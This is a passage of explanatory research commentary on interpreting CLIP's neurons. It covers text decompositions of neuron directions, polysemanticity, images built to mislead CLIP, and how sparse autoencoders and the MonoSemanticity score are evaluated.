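A neuron's direction lies in the same space as text vectors, so one can try to write it as a weighted sum of a few of them. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with a standard algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit. It repeatedly adds the text that best matches the part of the direction not yet accounted for, recalculating all the weights after each addition, until it has the required number of texts. The candidate texts were either the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's classes. With 128 texts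 per neuron, accuracy came close to the original model's.

Neuron #2914 in layer 9, for example, has "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" as its four most important single words. Its four most important descriptions mention a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The images with the largest second-order effects show cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that neurons like this are polysemantic, with each neuron corresponding to several, often unrelated, concepts.

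### Does a mixed list mean a mixed neuron?

A list of several texts is, by itself, weak evidence that a neuron represents several concepts, because matching pursuit returns several texts for almost any direction. If a neuron's direction is (0.71, 0.71), "yacht" is (1, 0) and "cabriolet" is (0, 1), the algorithm will return both words with equal weight. But the neuron might detect a single concept, such as luxury vehicles, that has the same vector as the neuron and that no candidate text describes.

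Using 128 texts makes this problem worse. The shared space of a ViT-B-32 has 512 dimensions, so any 128 independent vectors span a quarter of those dimensions, and the algorithm can pick the most useful 128 from as many as 30,000. By a rough calculation, it would recover over 90% of the squared length of almost any direction even if the candidates were random vectors. The first paper compared its sentences with random vectors, which would also be a useful comparison for neurons.

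Related work on whole images suggests that the result of such a comparison could depend on the measure. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rebuilt image vectors from a vocabulary of 15,000 words and phrases. The words often did no better than random vectors on cosine similarity, but they did much better on classification accuracy. Words therefore capture something that CLIP uses, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that each word in it is meaningful.

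Negative weights are harder still to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues ruled them out, partly because most concepts, such as tigers, have no opposite. Matching pursuit allows them. In its list of descriptions for neuron #974, a race has a negative weight and a hammerhead shark a positive one, but in its list of single words, "races" is positive and "dolphin" negative. The sign of a direction found in this way is arbitrary, so the two lists may use opposite signs. If so, the lists alone don't show whether the neuron writes toward races or away from them.

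Gentile and colleagues similarly criticize matching pursuit, which they say can return incoherent lists because it selects texts only to reconstruct the vector. Their version also rewards each new text for resembling those already chosen. This makes the lists easier to read, but it would be a poor test of whether neurons are polysemantic, since it would favor similar texts even for a neuron that mixes concepts.

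Neuron #2914 may detect one rather loose theme, wealth, since yachts, limousines, cabriolets, pinstriped suits and celebrities all suggest it. The motorhome fits less well, and the Bullmastiff not at all. "Luxury" is surely among the 30,000 common words but isn't among the top four, which counts a little against this reading. Images of rowing boats, rusty hatchbacks, jewellery and mansions could test this reading. If the neuron responds to the cheap vehicles and not to the jewellery, "vehicles" would be a better label than "luxury", and the neuron would still stand for one category, though a coarse one.

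Other neurons look less mixed. The top words for neuron #4 are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which could all come from captions about winter. So the claim that every neuron has several meanings seems too strong, even judging by the paper's own examples.

In one sense, #2914 has one meaning even if cars and boats are separate concepts. If its effect lies along one direction, it adds nearly the same thing to the image vector for a yacht as for a limousine, though the amount can vary. CLIP then has to rely on other neurons to tell the two vehicles apart. The "John" neuron in Llama is similar, since it adds the same name in two unrelated contexts.

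### Pictures that fool CLIP

If the overlap between concepts is real, it should sometimes cause mistakes. Gandelsman and colleagues used the neurons' texts to find things that CLIP might associate with the wrong class, and generated pictures that combined them with an object of the right class. CLIP then classified each picture as one of the two classes. The table shows how many of 100 pictures it got wrong, averaged over three runs. One column is for these pictures, and the others are for pictures based on words close to the difference between the two class names, texts for the neurons' indirect effects, and randomly chosen neurons.

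| Object shown → wrong answer | Second-order texts | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The second-order texts did best every time, clearly so for dog to deer and ship to truck. For bird to frog, their lead over similar words is smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the pictures didn't fool CLIP, so these overlaps are usually too weak to change its classification.

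This is better evidence than the lists, because it shows that the texts can predict errors in the output. If the lists were just what matching pursuit returns for any direction, they should have done no better than the texts of random neurons. The result for ships and automobiles also fits what #2914 seems to do. But the test pooled texts from 100 neurons at a time, so it can't show that any single neuron is polysemantic. Two neurons that each respond to one thing but write in slightly overlapping directions could cause the same error. A sharper test would be to mean-ablate #2914 alone on images of misclassified ships and check whether the score for "automobile" falls.

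### The method in ResNets

Later researchers have mostly built on the second-order method. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, also focus on what a neuron does to the output, and argue that a large activation alone doesn't show that a neuron matters for a concept. Because the second-order method is specific to CLIP, they trained a linear map from the activations of various vision models into CLIP's space. Their map gives each neuron a single direction by design, so it can't show whether one direction is enough.

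Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, tested this in CLIP's ResNets. A ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition, so its output isn't a simple sum over layers. But the neurons of the last convolutional layer feed directly into a final attention layer, so the output can be written as the same kind of sum, using those neurons' contributions.

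Using one direction per neuron reduced RN50x16's ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and even four directions per neuron reached only 70.0%. When Bu and Gandelsman gave each neuron-head pair its own direction, accuracy stayed at 70.7%. A neuron in these models can thus have different effects through different heads. For instance, neuron #624 responds to butterflies in general, but its effect through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman found that many pairs respond to a narrower range of images than whole neurons do, although some pairs still look polysemantic.

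Their examples also show how much the texts and images can differ. The top words for the butterfly-clothing pair are "butterfly", "roses" (negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothes. Neuron #2384 responds most strongly to pictures of routers, but its top words are "kobe", "alfa" (negative weight) and "redmond". Anyone with only the words would call this neuron polysemantic, but its top images suggest one concept.

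Bu and Gandelsman studied RN50x16 and RN50x64, not the RN50x4 that contains neuron 244. Their method should work there too, since neuron 244 is also in the last convolutional layer. It could show whether the neuron affects the image vector through the same heads for spiders as for Spider-Man. If the heads differed, the neuron would be affecting the vector in two different ways, which would greatly strengthen the case for counting two concepts.

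## Sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP

Text descriptions explain what each of CLIP's existing neurons adds to the image vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces those neurons with new units, called latents. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active latents out of a large set. If CLIP stores some concepts as directions spread over many neurons, as OpenAI's researchers suspected for San Francisco, an SAE might recover those directions.

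### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let v be a layer's activations for one input, a vector with d entries. The SAE computes

z = σ(E(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E turns v into a longer list of numbers, one per latent, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's direction in the original layer. The reconstruction v̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset b. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by d.

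In the simplest version σ is a ReLU, and training minimizes

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents' activations)

A larger λ penalizes activity more, so fewer latents fire. TopK SAEs drop the second term and keep only the K largest latents. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one image can use more latents than another. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct v reasonably well from its first few latents, then from a larger group, and so on, which encourages the early latents to cover broad concepts.

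In the earlier example, two neurons stored cats, cars and violins as three directions. An SAE with three latents could learn those directions, and a picture of a cat would then activate one latent instead of both neurons.

Researchers can train an SAE on a vision transformer's class token, which summarizes the image, or on its patch vectors, which also show where something is. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) trained SAEs on all patches of CLIP's ViT-B-32. Its ReLU SAEs typically had 300 to 700 active latents per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2. Several hundred active latents are sparse relative to the total of 49,152, but far too many for a person to read as a description of a patch.

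### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score for how focused a unit is. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) works as follows:

1. Turn every image into a vector with a separate image encoder, and take the cosine similarity of each pair. Pach and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.
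2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Give each pair of images a weight, which is the product of their two rescaled activations.
4. Take the weighted average of the similarities: MS = Σ (weight × similarity) / Σ weight.

Suppose two units each respond to three images, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. All other images have an activation of 0, so they don't affect the calculation. The first unit responds to photographs of parrots, and the second to a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and his written name. The similarities are invented.

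| Pair of images | Weight | Similarity, parrot unit | Similarity, Spider-Man unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| First and third | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Second and third | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted average (MS)** | | **0.79** | **0.18** |

The second unit is monosemantic because it responds to one character in three facets, but a unit that responds to phones, rulers and soup could score just as well. This is an inference from the formula, not a reported result. It assumes that DINOv2 gives such images low similarity scores, which would be easy to check with neuron 244's top images.

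Pach and colleagues used ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the problem should rarely arise in their experiments. But because there are few other kinds of images, a high score is weak evidence of whether a latent also responds to drawings or writing.

### Latents compared with the original units

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the class token of CLIP's ViT-L-14, using the residual stream after four different layers and the output of the final projection. The original "neurons" they compare the SAEs with are single coordinates of the residual stream or the projected vector, not MLP neurons. There is no reason to expect such coordinates to be meaningful, so they are an easy baseline to beat.

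The table shows Pach and colleagues' results for the final projection, using Matryoshka SAEs with about 20 active latents per image.

| | Original units | Expansion 1 | Expansion 4 | Expansion 16 | Expansion 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MS | 0.0135 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Best MS | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Worst MS | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Variance explained | n/a | 66.8% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

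The latents score clearly better than the original units, even when there are no more latents than units. At that width, about 90% of the latents beat the original units. But the best scores are much higher than the averages, and a typical latent scores far below 1.

The original units' scores are suspiciously uniform, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to models of places on Earth, suggests why. A unit that is equally active on every image scores the average similarity of all pairs of images, and the raw coordinates in that study also scored at this level. In CLIP, a coordinate can be positive or negative, and rescaling probably puts most images near the middle of the range. Suppose 100 koala photographs have a rescaled activation of 1 and 49,900 other images have 0.5. Pairs of koalas then get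 about 0.002% of the total weight, so the unit scores almost the same as one whose top images are random. A score of 0.01 therefore shows that a unit is active on nearly all images, and its strongest images could still be related.

The scores also depend on the image encoder. With CLIP's ViT-B in place of DINOv2, the original units average 0.48 and the latents at expansion 4 average 0.62. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, explain that CLIP's image vectors point in roughly similar directions. Pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. The two sets of results agree better when measured by how much of the gap between the original units' score and 1 the latents close, which is 22% with DINOv2 and 27% with CLIP.

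Filus and Pokuciński also show a latent from a DINOv3 SAE whose top images mix animals, textures, boats and food. This latent scored about 0.3, higher than the average latent in the table, although scores from different encoders aren't strictly comparable. They propose a score that measures how many other latents two images share, which needs no outside encoder. The Spider-Man unit might still score low, since a photograph and a written name may share few other latents.

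Stricter sparsity (a lower K) raises the average MS but loses more of the information in the layer. With the width held fixed, increasing K from 1 to 50 lowered the average MS from 0.37 to 0.07 and raised the variance explained from 31.3% to 74.9%.

As the SAEs get wider, the best score reaches 1.00 at expansion 64, but the average falls. Some latents in the widest SAEs must also have all or nearly all their activity on about nine images or fewer, because the formula doesn't otherwise allow a score of −0.12. A latent that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, so such latents may partly explain the perfect scores.

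The average MS also rises with depth, from 0.05 after layer 11 to 0.23 after layer 22 at expansion 4. In *CLIP ViT L scope*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal report a similar pattern for eight SAEs that they released for a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset. Each has 65,536 latents and a K of 32. Accuracy on an automated interpretability test was 73% at layer 11, 91% at layer 20 and 86% at layer 22. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, the post announcing them, describes these findings as preliminary. Part of the rise in MS might come from the score itself, because a latent for a texture or colour would fire on many different objects.

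### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues showed pairs of image grids to 71 online workers. Each grid contained the 16 images that activated one unit most strongly, and the workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 pairs, with three answers each, the majority chose the grid from the unit with the higher monosemanticity score (MS) 82.8% of the time.

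Agreement was 57% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, 71% when they differed by 0.2 to 0.3, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more. The researchers chose pairs that covered the whole range of differences fairly evenly. Random pairs would usually have closer scores, so agreement on them would be lower than 82.8%. The study supports using MS to tell very focused units from very mixed ones. Because the workers saw only the top images, it can't support claims about weaker activations.

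### Changing a latent and watching the output

Joseph and colleagues tested how a latent affects CLIP's output by setting it to a high value on every patch and measuring how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. It is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about 1/n if the probability spreads evenly over n words. They counted a latent as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over about ten words or fewer.

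In a sample of 12,000 latents from layer 11, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to one word. In deeper layers, 10–15% of latents were steerable, a share similar to that of the original units. Because the SAE has 64 times as many units, at these rates it would have more than 5,000 steerable latents, compared with about 100 steerable units in the original layer.

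Steering a quarter of the latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the original units reached about 50. The SAE reached eleven times as many words because it had 64 times as many units. On average, each latent reached fewer words than each original unit did.

A steerable latent may have more than one meaning. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would get the same steerability score as one promoting two related words. A latent with one meaning may also promote several words. One promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach", perhaps because the vocabulary had no word for its concept.

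A unit can have broader effects than the inputs that activate it suggest. When Pach and colleagues fed altered CLIP activations to LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, a latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA produce text about any kind of dog. They suggest that LLaVA may not distinguish the breeds well.

Joseph and colleagues also suppressed latents that might cause CLIP to misclassify images. In photographs of celebrities, they looked for latents that were more active for blond hair, then set them to zero while CLIP classified people as men or women. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. The published percentages move in steps of 1/180, so the gain is probably six more correct pictures out of 180. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds cause CLIP to make errors, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%.

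The gains were larger when accuracy on other groups was allowed to fall by up to 4%, with the worst groups reaching 86.7% and 36.6%. Suppressing original units chosen by the same rule reached only 80.6% and 22.4%, and suppressing random latents did almost nothing. This is fairly good evidence that the latents separate blond hair and backgrounds from other information better than the original coordinates do. But the best results come from trying several SAEs and all 12 layers, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

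Suppressing 495 latents linked to written text also made CLIP harder to mislead with words, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. So the last layer of this model, at least, must represent much of the information from writing along different directions from information from photographs. Neuron 244 responds to both, but CLIP as a whole may still represent them separately.

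### How many concepts are there?

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 65,536 latents at layer 22 of CLIP's ViT-L-14. Only 18.8% scored above average on both interpretability and steerability. Much of this low figure is due to the thresholds, because only 38.7% were above average on interpretability and 43.9% on steerability. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17.0% would pass both. The actual figure is only slightly higher, so how easy a latent is to name is a poor guide to whether it can steer the output.

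The SAE also failed to match 27–45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet. The method labels each latent with only the best-fitting concept, so some concepts may be missing because a near-synonym fitted better. Still, having many more latents than concepts doesn't guarantee that each concept gets a latent.

Some latents may be unused. In Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of SAE types, 52,965 of the 65,536 latents in a TopK SAE never fired, compared with four in a Matryoshka SAE.

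As an SAE gets wider, a broad latent may split into narrower ones. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature in a language model that becomes separate latents for algebra and geometry. This makes it hard to count a neuron's meanings with an SAE. A narrow SAE might have one latent for everything to do with Spider-Man, while a wider SAE trained on the same network might have separate latents for costumes, comic panels and lettering.

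A latent for a combination of concepts can even lower the training loss. In the example with cats, cars and violins, an image with a cat and a car has the activations (1, 0). An SAE with three latents needs two of them active to represent this, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A fourth latent pointing along (1, 0) would reduce the penalty to λ. If such images were common, the SAE could learn a "cat and car" latent, although the network stores the two separately.

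MS also favours narrow latents. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, with five nested groups of latents, on photographs of plants and animals. The average MS was 0.06 in the first group and 0.24 in the last, where latents tended to respond to more closely related species. A latent for all birds would probably score lower than one for parrots, even though "bird" is as much a concept as "parrot".

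### Would a random network do as well?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each latent and used the description to predict where the latent would fire. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

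However, latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens in trained models, while they stayed simple in random ones. A random network can pass on structure already in its input, and a latent that fires for one word is easy to describe. The objection may be weaker for images, because a word is the same token each time, whereas two photographs of a koala have few pixels in common. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized CLIP would test this directly.

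In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and instead held parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. In artificial data with known features, three of four SAE types found only 7–9% of the features, though they explained 71% of the variance.

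*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* ran a similar check on MS itself. SAEs with trained encoders but fixed random decoder directions achieved 83–87% of the fully trained SAEs' gain in MS over a uniformly active unit. If CLIP behaves similarly, most of the rise in MS from 0.01 to 0.23 could come from making units fire rarely, and only a small part from finding the right directions.

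### The layer that contains neuron 244

No one seems to have published an SAE for the RN50x4 layer that contains neuron 244, the Spider-Man neuron. The closest work appears to be a student report on CLIP's smaller ResNet-50. The experiments above all use vision transformers, mostly their residual streams, so they don't show whether neuron 244 mixes concepts.

An SAE for that layer would take the 2,560 channel activations at each position as its input. If one latent's direction lay almost entirely along channel 244, that latent would match the neuron, which would fit Cammarata's view that SAEs separate things that were not mixed. The neuron would look more like a mixture if separate latents for spiders and Spider-Man both had large decoder weights on the channel. Finding these separate latents would be most convincing in narrow SAEs, because a wide one might separate spiders from Spider-Man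 for the same reason that it separates golden retrievers from other dogs.
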